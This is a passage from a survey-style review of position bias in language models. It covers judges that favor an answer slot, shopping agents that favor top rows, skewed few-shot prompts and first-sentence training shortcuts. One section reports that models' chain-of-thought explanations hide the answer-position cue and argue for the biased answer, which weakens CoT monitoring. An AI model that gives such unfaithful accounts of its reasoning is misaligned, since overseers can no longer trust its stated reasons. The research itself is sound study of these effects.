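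Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, ran twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with separate verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. On average, judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of cases and whichever came second in 4.2%. In 64.8% of cases, swapping the order did not change the verdict. By subtraction, the other 16.0% had a tie in one order only. Noise alone would favor each position equally often, so the 10.8-point difference suggests a preference for the first.

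That average depends heavily on a few weak judges. Qwen2.5-7B chose the answer in the first slot in both orders in 45.7% of cases, and the answer in the second slot in 3.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 2.2% and 1.1%. GPT-5 favored the second slot, with 1.0% for the first and 6.1% for the second. DeepSeek-V3 favored the two slots almost equally, at 3.9% and 4.0%, but it gave the same verdict in both orders only 78.0% of the time, mostly because it often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

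### The slot next to the article

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarize 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. They kept each summary to about a tenth of the article's length because judges had favored longer summaries. Four judges then compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. They did this once with the article above the summaries and once with it below. When they could not declare a tie, the judges picked the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs.

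The table gives the percentage of pairs for each slot. The last column is the percentage of verdicts that changed when the researchers repeated identical prompts, with the summaries first, for 50 of the articles.

| Judge | Article first: first slot twice | Article first: second slot twice | Summaries first: first slot twice | Summaries first: second slot twice | Changed on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
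| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 14.9 |

The last column gives a baseline for noise. If a judge ignores order, two identical calls also conflict with probability 2q(1 − q), so its verdicts should change as often on repetition as after a swap. With the summaries first, GPT-OSS-120b reversed 23.7% of its verdicts, with the reversals split almost evenly between the two slots, and noise could account for more than half of them. GPT-4o-mini reversed 45.9%, and noise can explain hardly any of those reversals. It picked the first slot both times on 10.2% of pairs, and even that is too many to be noise, so it apparently favors the first slot for some pairs and the second for others.

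Noise can be substantial when the answers are close in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. The order was random in each run, so some of this disagreement may be an order effect. Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer, "A", in 72% of pairs. But Yagubyan uses "A" both for a particular answer and for whichever came first, so the model could have been favoring the content instead of the position.

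Zarei and colleagues tested eight combinations of judge and layout. In seven of them, the judge favored the summary position next to the article, although GPT-OSS-120b did so by only one point when the summaries came first. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favored the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when the article came after them. Its preference seems to be for a position relative to the article, so neither "prefers the first answer" nor "prefers the last answer" describes it well.

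### A model with an order term

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to turn the results of paired comparisons into scores. Each answer has a quality θ, and the probability that one beats another depends on the difference. Adding a position coefficient κ gives

P(first answer wins) = σ(θ_first − θ_second + κ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A judge with a positive κ favors the answer in the first slot, and one with a negative κ favors the answer in the second. Here is how a judge with κ = 1 would choose between two answers that differ in quality by 0, 2 or 4, assuming its two verdicts are independent.

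| Quality gap | Same answer twice | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.3% | 53.4% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 25.6% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 94.7% | 4.7% | 0.6% |

The same κ changes far fewer verdicts when one answer is clearly better, but the ratio between the last two columns stays constant. If g is the quality gap, the odds that the first slot wins are e^(g + κ) with the better answer first and e^(−g + κ) with it second. Multiplying them cancels g, so

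P(first slot twice) / P(second slot twice) = e^(2κ).

Half the logarithm of this ratio therefore estimates κ in a way that doesn't depend on how close the answers are. For GPT-5 in PRIMEAPE, it gives about −0.9, and for Phi-4-mini, a much weaker judge, about 0.7. These figures are rough because the formula doesn't account for ties, but they suggest that GPT-5's preference for a slot is no weaker than Phi-4-mini's. GPT-5 picked the same slot twice in only 7.1% of cases, compared with 23.1% for Phi-4-mini, but this may be because it detects larger differences in quality between the answers.

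Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* when they fitted the model to fifteen judges. Each set of 30 answers contained exactly five with no false statements, which a judge should rank at the top. The estimated κ was 1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.95 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B. Yet the three stronger judges found all five correct answers, while Llama found only half of them. Every pair appeared in both orders, so any advantage for a slot mostly cancelled out. The Opus figure comes from a single set of answers. Not all strong judges have a large position preference, since κ was only 0.01 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

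### What the comparisons can identify

Xu and colleagues also show that comparisons alone can't measure a preference for long answers. If the model includes a bonus for length, raising the quality of every long answer and lowering the bonus by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged, so more data of the same kind can't help. The order term avoids this problem because the same answer can appear in either slot.

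If a new system's answers always come first and an old system's always come second, the position term κ adds the same amount to every comparison, and no analysis can tell a better new system from a preference for the first slot. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) work out exactly when the two can be separated. Showing one pair in both orders is enough, provided the comparisons link all the answers together. A cycle of comparisons can also work without any swapped pair. If x is shown before y, y before z, and z before x, the answers' qualities cancel and the log-odds of the three first-slot wins add up to 3κ.

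The estimate applies to one judge with one prompt. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore combines a shared position term with a deviation for each judge. A shared term alone would average over judges with opposite preferences, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-chat (κ = −2.40 in the tests by Xu and colleagues).

### Closer answers

Most of the evidence suggests that judges use position to break ties rather than pursue a particular slot. A tie-breaker should matter most when the answers are close. In the tests reported in *J4R* (2025), judges gave the same verdict in both orders less often as the tasks got harder, and did very poorly on reasoning problems. Shi and colleagues (2025), cited by Zarei and colleagues, found more position bias when the answers were closer in quality.

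Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had judges compare each of 4,000 answers with itself. Nemotron-3-Nano declared a tie only 42.3% of the time, and on average it favored the first slot by almost one point on a scale from −2 to 2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B declared ties 95.8% and 99.6% of the time, respectively.

Those two judges do prefer one slot when the answers differ. Gondara and colleagues measured this by writing the verdict as q + b in one order and −q + b in the other, where q is the preference for one answer and b the preference for the first slot. Averaging the two verdicts leaves b, which was −0.33 for both judges, so they leaned towards the second slot. Identical texts are easy to recognize, so these judges seem to prefer a slot when they are unsure which answer is better, not whenever the answers are equally good.

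Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs whose verdicts reversed were barely more similar in wording than the others, with average similarity scores of 0.876 and 0.868. This is weak evidence against the tie-breaker, because two summaries can share most of their words and still differ in one important fact. When the same judges rated separate criteria and could declare ties, most of them reversed far more often on informativeness than on fluency. For GPT-5-mini with the summaries first, the rates were 20.3% for informativeness and 0.0% for fluency, because it called nearly every pair equally fluent.

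The verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped also formed a coherent ranking. Among groups of three summaries for which a judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs, at most 1.7% contained a cycle in which x beat y, y beat z and z beat x. Random winners would produce a cycle in 25% of groups. These judges evidently respond to content, but position overrides it in some comparisons.

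Claude Haiku 4.5 is the best candidate for a judge that pursues a particular slot. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on news summaries, and this model's result depended on the order for 908 pairs. The second slot won both times in 794 of them, and the first slot won both times in one. But Xu and colleagues estimated a κ of only 0.05 for the same model on their factual answers. GPT-4o-mini was also inconsistent, favoring the first slot in *PRIMEAPE* (22.1% against 6.7%) and the second in *BayesJudge* (273 pairs against 27). A location goal should carry over to new tasks, and these preferences do not, although differences in prompt layout could explain some of the changes in direction.

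### Newer judges and longer lists

Newer judges still show some position preference. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight models compare chatbot answers that contain advertising. Only GPT-5.4 had an estimated order effect statistically compatible with zero in both test conditions. Most of the others favored the version shown second, and Llama 4 Maverick favored the first.

With longer lists, the effect depends on how they are presented to the judge. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five answers at once, and an answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% if position had no effect. This spread is modest, but too large to be noise with 15,000 rankings. The percentages are averages over judges, so opposite position preferences may have partly cancelled out.

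Gondara and colleagues instead broke each list into pairs and always put the answer listed earlier in the first slot. A preference for the first slot therefore helped the first of four answers in all of its comparisons, and a preference for the second slot helped the last answer in all of its comparisons. Nemotron selected the first-listed answer in 67.5% of these lists, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash selected the last-listed answer in 44.6%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Neither judge ever saw a whole list, but the fixed order made a preference between two slots look like a preference for one end of the list.

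### Averaging, ties and training

The simplest remedy is to ask in both orders and combine the verdicts. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps a preference only if both orders agree and otherwise picks the winner at random. This removes the systematic advantage of a slot, but it doubles the number of calls and doesn't correct other biases. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, voting over both orders found 61% of the correct answers, the same as plain counting, while correcting for length raised the share to 85%. Plain counting already used both orders in those tests, so the vote had little position bias left to remove.

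Cai and colleagues point out that averaging the two orders isn't quite the same as removing κ. If the better answer leads by 2 and κ is also 2, it wins 98% of the time in the first slot and 50% in the second, which averages to 74%. Without a position effect, it would win 88% of the time. Averaging still favors the better answer, but makes the two answers look closer than they are.

Adding a term for answer order to a model of the verdicts also helps when the answers don't appear equally often in each position. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges. In one test with five order-sensitive judges, they kept only 5% of the comparisons in swapped order. A pooled model that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human preferences, while models with a separate order term for each judge stayed stable.

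Zarei and colleagues found that letting a judge declare a tie instead of guessing often just changes the form of its inconsistency. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's rate of picking the same slot twice fell from 27.1% to 12.8%. But it declared a tie in only one order for another 26.4% of pairs, which raised total disagreement to 39.2%. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of picking the same slot twice rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, although it declared a tie in only one of its 1,200 pairs, so merely mentioning ties in the prompt changed how it chose between the slots.

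Allowing ties and asking for a written analysis of each summary worked better. When the judges rated each criterion separately, this combination cut total disagreement by 44% to 65%. Much of the improvement came from ties. The judges declared a tie in both orders in over half of the comparisons and consistently picked a winner in only 9% to 29%. When GPT-4o-mini did pick a winner in both orders, it still picked the same slot 42% to 51% of the time, about the rate expected from random choice. The study has no human ratings to show whether the more consistent verdicts are also more accurate.

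Another approach is to train the judge not to depend on order. *J1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning and rewards the judge only if it picks the right answer in both orders. Always picking the first slot then gets no reward, while flipping a coin each time succeeds in a quarter of cases. Under an ordinary reward for correct verdicts, the two strategies would do equally well, since each is right half the time.

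J4R puts both orders of a pair in one group and scores each verdict against the group's average. A judge that always picks the first slot then scores above average in one order and below average in the other, so the update discourages picking that slot when doing so gives the wrong answer. Without the grouping, the training algorithm would treat the two orders as separate examples, even if both were in the training data. *MJ1* (2026) extends the two-order reward to judges that also take images as input.

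These rewards require pairs with a known better answer, which are harder to get for summaries or essays than for mathematics. They also don't remove a preference for length if the longer answer is usually the better one in the training data. Swapping two answers varies only one aspect of the layout, so a judge could learn to choose consistently when the article is above the summaries and still favor one position when the article is below them.

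## Shopping agents shown products in random places on a page

Products on a shopping page are arranged in rows and columns, so a model can favor one part of the page, similar to how the maze agent favored one corner. A judge that favors the first of two answers looks less like the maze agent, because the answers in its prompt have only an order.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured such preferences with a mock online shop called ACES. The shopping agent is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. It gets a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and a request to find a good product for someone with no particular requirements. It explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart.

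The team ran about 500 trials in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. In every trial they shuffled the products, randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and gave some of them tags such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Better products were equally likely to appear anywhere on the page, so quality can't explain why a model chooses more often from one row.

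### From a coefficient to a price

The analysis uses a conditional logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model with an order term from two options to eight. Each product j gets a score

U_j = row + column + tags + b₁ ln(price) + b₂ rating + b₃ ln(reviews) + product,

where the last term is the general appeal of that particular product. The probability of choosing it is

P(j) = e^(U_j) / (e^(U_1) + … + e^(U_8)).

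Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient for the top row is 1.224. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top therefore multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^1.224, or about 3.4, if the rest of the page stays the same. A product with a 10% chance in the bottom row would have a 27% chance in the top row. The same move multiplies the odds by 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The models all tend to choose products in the top row, but they differ in which columns they favor. The table shows how often each model would choose each position if all eight products were identical, based on the fitted coefficients. Without a position effect, every figure would be 12.5%.

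| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| | bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| | bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| | bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

The statistical model adds the row and column effects, so it can't show whether GPT-4.1 favors the whole left column or only the top left corner.

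The price coefficient can be used to express the effect of a higher row as a price increase. For Claude Sonnet 4 the coefficient is −1.623, so a seller whose product moves up a row could multiply its price by e^(1.224/1.623), or 2.13, without losing sales. The higher row is worth a price increase of 113% for Claude, 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini. An "Overall Pick" tag is worth 92%, 65% and 138%, respectively. The row figures for Claude and GPT-4.1 are near or beyond the edge of the data, because about 98% of the random price changes were smaller than a doubling or a halving.

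These preferences can also change without notice. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. In a simpler analysis with only position and product terms, the top-row coefficient went from −0.071 to 0.586. The update thus replaced a tiny preference for the bottom row with a much larger one for the top row. Both versions disfavored the two left-hand columns.

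### The top of the page or the start of the input

A vision-language model's preference for the top row could be a preference for a region of the image or for whatever comes first in the input. These models commonly receive an image as a sequence of small patches, ordered row by row, so the top of the image is also the earliest part of the sequence.

Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain text list of the eight products and no images. The position effects remained, so reading screenshots isn't their only cause. Moving a product from last place to first multiplied its odds of being chosen by 7.5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.9 for GPT-4.1. For Gemini, the odds were highest in third place, at 2.0 times those in last place, though this result comes from only 100 trials per category.

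GPT-4.1 most favors the first place both in the list and on the page, counting the grid row by row, and Gemini most favors the third place in both. In the list, Claude's preference falls almost steadily from the first place to the last, but on the page, it favors the top left corner less than any other place in the top row. A preference for early items could explain why Claude favors the top row, but not why it disfavors the left column.

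The agent's preference for the first place in the list could partly be a preference for writing "1". On their poster for the study, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues show the list as the agent receives it. Each product has a number that matches its place, and the agent answers with that number.

In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) separate these possibilities in three newer models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash. They drew shelf units with twelve products on four shelves, put every product in every place, and labeled the products A to L in reading order, reverse order or random order. They then used a conditional logit model to estimate separate effects for the letter, the place and the product.

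All three models preferred certain letters and certain places. The letter A multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 2.3 to 8.8 compared with an average letter in the same place. The top shelf multiplied the odds by 1.9 to 3.3 compared with the bottom shelf. For people choosing from shelf photographs, that figure is about 1.1. The models could read labels on the bottom shelf about as accurately as those on the top shelf, so they weren't simply missing the lower products.

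Kim and colleagues then turned the picture upside down, keeping the letters upright. Qwen and Claude now favored the physical bottom shelf, which was at the top of the image. Across four orientations, being at the top of the image raised Claude's log-odds of choosing a product by 1.28, while being on the physical top shelf lowered them by 0.03. Both positions affected GPT-6 Luna's choices, adding 0.55 for the top of the image and 0.34 for the top shelf. Qwen and Claude therefore favored a position in the image rather than a position on the shelves.

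Another test suggests that the preference for the top of the picture is partly a preference for whatever comes first. When the four shelves were shown as separate images in random order, Claude favored the first shelf shown by 1.43 and had almost no preference for the physical top shelf. Qwen also favored the first image, by 0.31 to 0.41. The estimate for GPT-6 Luna is too uncertain to use. With text lists, Claude and GPT-6 Luna favored the top shelf when it was listed first but not when it was listed last.

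In Claude Haiku 5.5, at least, much of what looks like a preference for a region is therefore a preference for early input. This pattern isn't universal, since GPT-6 Luna favored the lower part of the image in photographs of real shelves, even when gray boxes hid the labeled products. When Kim and colleagues turned the photographs upside down, the model still favored the bottom of the image. It therefore favors the top of drawn shelves but the bottom of shelf photographs, which is poor transfer for a supposed location goal.

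### Instructions and clear differences

Allouah and colleagues also added "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" to the ACES prompt. The top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 1.076 to 0.977 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.659 to 0.420 for Gemini, so most of the effect remained. They describe Claude's change as not statistically significant, although it is about three times its standard error. In the text list, Claude's coefficient for the first place fell only from 2.010 to 1.947.

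Telling the agent that the user was price-sensitive, in addition to the first instruction, had a much larger effect. It roughly halved the top-row coefficient for Claude, reduced GPT-4.1's to 0.616, and made the price coefficients three to six times as large. As a result, being in the top row offset a price increase of only about 11% for Claude and 7% for GPT-4.1, down from roughly a doubling. Gemini came to favor the bottom row slightly.

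How much place matters relative to price also depends on how complicated the comparison is. In another ACES test, the eight products were identical except that one was 10% cheaper, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the cheaper one every time. The fitted coefficients predict only about a 30% chance of choosing a product with a 10% discount, even in the place Claude favors most. Apparently, place can influence the choice when products differ in many ways at once but has very little influence when one product is plainly the better buy.

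Small differences in rating determined the choice less reliably. When one product was rated 0.1 higher and everything else was equal, Claude failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials. In their explanations for such choices, models sometimes treated all the products as identical and sometimes dismissed the difference as insignificant.

### The first of two products

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an audit from October 2026, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo gave models two product descriptions as text, one headed "Left option" and the other "Right option", and asked for a recommendation. One description usually contained an extra selling point, such as "Recommended by audio experts", and the team raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. Each product came first equally often.

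GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. The share rose to about 65% when the selling point was so weak that a price increase of less than 3% cancelled its effect. The left option always came first, so these trials don't show whether GPT-4o優favored the first option or the left one.

The team also tested the effect of the first slot using two identical products with no selling points. At equal prices, every model almost always chose the first product. The table shows how much more the first product had to cost before the models chose it only half the time.

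| Model | Price increase that cancels the first slot |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro, Llama-3.1-8B | at least 80% |

The smallest price increase tested was 2%, so the values near 1% mean only that the preference had mostly gone by 2%. For the first four models, the first slot decides the choice between identical products but has almost no effect once one costs slightly more. The last two models barely respond to price, so their high figures don't necessarily reflect a stronger preference for the first slot.

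*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar behavior in models told to choose at random. Several models kept choosing the same place in a set of identical paper slips.

Position was much harder to override when Buecheler and colleagues showed the two products side by side in a screenshot. The model chose the first option in 100% of trials at equal prices and in 78% when the prices differed by 30%. The pricier product came first in half of those unequal-price trials. It must have won at least 56% of that half, even if the cheaper product always won when it came first. The pricier product had a slightly more appealing photograph, which may account for some of this. But a position preference that only breaks ties between equal products can't explain the result unless the model often failed to process the prices.

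### A term in a trade-off

The newer shopping models rarely choose the product in the position they usually favor when it is clearly wrong for the user, unlike the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. When Kim and colleagues replaced a general category with a specific need, such as something to check for a fever, the three models found the one suitable product on 90% to 96% of shelves, and at least 91% of the time when it was on the bottom shelf.

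Position therefore works more like a bonus added to a product's score, and other factors can outweigh it. In ACES, a price cut, a better rating and an "Overall Pick" tag all moved choices in the expected direction. Kim and colleagues found that a fixed bonus for each letter and position predicted new answers about as well as more complicated models did. But which other factors matter depends on the request. In Kim and colleagues' three models, prices had no detectable effect when the request didn't mention a budget, even though the models could read nearly all of them. When the budget was tight, a 1% price increase cut a product's chances of being chosen by roughly 2% to 6%.

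The origin of the bonus is unknown. Nobody has identified a stage in these models' training when choosing from the top row earned a reward. One suggestion is that the bonus comes from ordinary screen layouts. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tested 19 models on finding items in screenshots, and 15 were more accurate when the target was "left of" something than when it was "right of" it. Western interfaces often put important controls on the left, so a model could have learned to expect targets there. That would be a coincidence in the training data, but it would not necessarily have involved a reward.

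Position preferences differ between models and tasks more than they should if they all came from one common layout pattern in the training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash avoids the left-hand columns in ACES. In a visual search task in *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025), GPT-4o favored the top right corner and Claude Sonnet the bottom left. *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-5 Nano had little bias on pictures of objects but favored the right-hand image in 67% of cases when the images were crowded desktop screens.

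## Prompt examples and supervised training sets with skewed answer positions

In most of the tests so far, the models already had position preferences, and nobody could say what in training had caused them. Researchers can also make the goal coincide with a position themselves, as Koch and colleagues did by putting the cheese in the same corner of every maze. For a language model, they can skew the positions of correct answers in the prompt's examples or in a training set.

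### Worked examples with the same letter

Prompts often begin with a few solved questions, called few-shot examples, that show the model what to do. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman reordered the options in these examples so that the correct answer was always A. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and looked at questions whose correct answer wasn't A.

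According to the breakdown by Gao (2026), in *[Replication] Turpin et al.: Unfaithful CoT on BIG-Bench Hard*, the always-A examples in this study lowered accuracy by 18.7 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.7 points for Claude 1.0. The 36.3-point drop, often cited as "up to 36%", came from another test of GPT-3.5, in which the prompt had no examples but named a randomly chosen option as probably correct. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the 36% figure to the reordering.

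The models reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and virtually none mentioned the cue. They annotated 104 explanations in more detail and found that 73% argued for the biased answer, and 15% did so without any detectable error. The cues therefore often changed the argument as well as the final answer.

### Repeats on newer models

The always-A prompts have since become a standard test. *BeHonest* (2024), for example, uses them on 1,928 questions whose answer isn't A.

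In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested reasoning models and ordinary ones on five of the original tasks, using examples in which the correct answer always came first. Both kinds of model showed a moderate gap in accuracy between test questions where the correct answer came first and those where it didn't. Their reasoning rarely mentioned the order.

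This gap alone doesn't prove that the examples caused it, because a model may already favor the first option. The team also tested models that take images, comparing the effects of 25 skewed examples with those of 25 ordinary ones. These tests used several kinds of cue, including option order and written hints. Across all the cues, skewed examples widened the gaps for models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The gaps didn't measurably increase for the other models, and many were already large with ordinary examples or none.

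Gao repeated the always-A test on Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 50 questions from each of three tasks. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on questions about causes, 6.0 on sentences about sports and 2.0 on a humor task. These drops are weak evidence because they amount to three, three and one questions, respectively. Gao notes that the first two drops are larger than Claude 1.0's 4.7 points, but Gao's samples also included questions whose answer was A, where following the pattern helps.

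In one of the mistakes, the model chose a letter that contradicted its own reasoning. It had to judge whether "John Carlson fumbled the ball" was plausible (A) or implausible (B). It explained that Carlson plays ice hockey, which has no ball, and then answered "(A) implausible". This looks like an action proxy, since the judgment of the content was unaffected. On a question about a casino game, however, the reasoning changed direction halfway through and ended up supporting option A.

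The strongest models in these repeats barely responded to the pattern. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, each preceded by three examples whose answer was B. When the right answer wasn't B, the models chose B only 1% to 2% of the time, no more than ordinary mistakes would produce. But when the prompt instead contained an explicit but wrong hint, such as "The correct answer is option B", they followed it 74% to 85% of the time.

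*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) reports larger effects on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Examples with patterned answer positions changed 10% to 34% of the answers of seven reasoning models. The models' accuracy without the pattern was only 7% to 31%.

### Examples as evidence about the answer key

The difference between the medical questions and the harder exam makes sense if a model treats the examples as evidence about where answers tend to be. Suppose it starts with no idea how often each of four letters is correct, so that every possible mix is equally likely. After n examples with the answer A,

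P(next answer is A) = (n + 1) / (n + 4).

With three examples, A has a probability of 4/7 and each other letter has 1/7, so A is four times as likely as any other letter. The model can multiply these probabilities by the ones it assigns from the content alone, then rescale the results to add up to 1. For example, say the right answer is D and the other letters evenly split the remaining content-based probability. If the content alone gives D 90%, D ends up with 82%. If it gives D only 30%, D ends up with 18% and A with 55%.

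The same three examples therefore determine the model's choice when it doesn't know the answer, but have little effect otherwise. There is no evidence that models do this calculation, but the results follow the same pattern. Under this account, the model uses the examples to break ties, which is reasonable because their pattern would be a useful clue if the real answer key shared it. The CoinRun agent is harder to defend this way because it ran past a coin that was visible on the screen.

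A model that can learn from examples should also be more sensitive to accidental patterns in them. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) concludes that larger models are no less prone to such shortcuts, and sometimes more prone. The results of Afolabi and colleagues are an exception, but they come from questions that the models could mostly already answer.

Few-shot examples can increase position bias even when nobody intends it. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), adding them lowered a medical model's accuracy and raised its position bias from 0.137 to 0.472. This score measures how far the distribution of the model's answer letters departed from the true distribution. Li and colleagues also found that five examples widened the gaps of several models they tested.

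A model's failure to mention the pattern is weak evidence about what it represents internally. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used a more visible cue, a black square beside the correct option in every example and beside one option of the test question. When three reasoning models switched to the marked option, they mentioned the square's influence 17% to 35% of the time, compared with 3% for the best non-reasoning model. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to mention cues that seem a reasonable basis for an answer, such as a deliberate mark, than cues that don't, such as an option's place in a list.

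### Every answer in the first sentence

A pattern in the prompt affects a language model only while that prompt is in use. Supervised training, in which a model learns from questions with known answers, can produce a lasting preference for an answer position, like the maze agent's preference for a corner, which was stored in its network.

In the classic experiment, *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied extractive question answering, in which a model reads a passage and a question and marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Their main dataset was SQuAD, which has 87,599 training questions about short passages. They kept only the 28,263 questions whose answer was in the first sentence and trained three models on them: BERT, a Google model that reads text but doesn't write it; XLNet, a similar model that encodes the distances between words; and BiDAF,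 an older design.

The table shows F1 scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one. The second column is for models trained on a random sample of SQuAD, and the others are for models trained on an equally large set of examples whose answers are all in the first sentence of the passage.

| Model | Random sample, all test questions | First-sentence training, all test questions | Test answer in first sentence | Test answer elsewhere |
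|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.06 | 37.48 | 85.81 | 12.12 |
| XLNet | 88.32 | 45.27 | 87.24 | 16.77 |
| BiDAF | 70.52 | 27.92 | 72.91 | 4.34 |

BERT's shortcut resembles the maze agent's location proxy more closely than most preferences in current language models do. The experimenters made the answer's position predictable during training, and when the answer was elsewhere, the model mostly kept choosing words from the first sentence. It had learned more than a fixed output, since it still had to find the right phrase within that sentence. It also relied on position even though the passages made the answers clear enough. With ordinary training on all of SQuAD, BERT scored 88.61 on the questions whose answer was outside the first sentence.

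It is less certain that the skewed model could still have found those answers. Ko and colleagues compared each word's initial vector with its vector in BERT's last layer, as a rough measure of how much information about the word survives. In the skewed model, more survived at the front of the passage and less after the first few words. The model may therefore have partly lost the ability to use later sentences, which would make its failure less like goal misgeneralization and more like a loss of skill.

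The problem also appeared outside SQuAD. When BERT was trained only on examples with the answer in the first sentence, its score fell from 69.94 to 27.99 on questions about CNN news articles and from 78.79 to 56.79 on questions from Google searches, although these skewed training sets were also smaller than the full ones.

### What "first" is measured from

The model could have learned to choose words near the start of the text, in the first sentence, or early relative to the rest of the passage. Ko and colleagues changed the training passages in two ways that help distinguish these possibilities.

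Cutting every training passage down to its first sentence raised BERT's score on ordinary test passages from 37.48 to 81.18. All the answers were already in the first sentence, so their distance from the start of the passage did not change. If the model had simply learned the positions where answers occurred, cutting the passages should not have helped.

A likely reason is that the model learns as much from where answers never are. An extractive model gives each word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. (It does this separately for the start and the end of the answer.) Each training step then changes the score of word i in proportion to

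yᵢ − pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the word's current probability and yᵢ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for every other. With full passages, every step lowers the scores of later words, whatever they say, so the model can learn to reject late positions in general. A passage of one sentence has no later words to reject.

Second, Ko and colleagues kept the whole passages but shuffled the sentences so the answers were spread throughout, which raised the score to 81.90. This is like moving the coin around in CoinRun. They don't recommend either change as a general solution, because a model can't learn to combine information across sentences from passages that are cut or scrambled.

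They also trained models on answers from later sentences only. BERT's overall score was 43.14 when all the training answers were in the second sentence, 52.89 for the third, 58.01 for the fourth and 66.69 for the fifth or later. A rule based on sentence number should fit the fourth sentence about as well as the first. A rule based on distance in words from the start of the passage should fit it less well, because the fourth sentence starts at a different word in each passage. The rising scores therefore suggest that the shortcut depends at least partly on distance in words, although the last group also covered several sentences.

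XLNet's results show that the shortcut doesn't require a numbered code for each position. XLNet represents how far apart words are instead, and its score was still 43 points lower than with the random sample. In another test, BERT received randomly chosen position numbers in increasing order, which raised its score only to 50.49. This was a mild disturbance, though, because the test used 384 of the 512 available numbers, so early words still got low ones.

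### Training alongside a fixed prior

Ko and colleagues' best repair leaves the passages intact. During training, it combines the model's probability for each word, pᵢ, with a fixed prior, bᵢ, that reflects only where the training answers are:

p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + g(X) log bᵢ).

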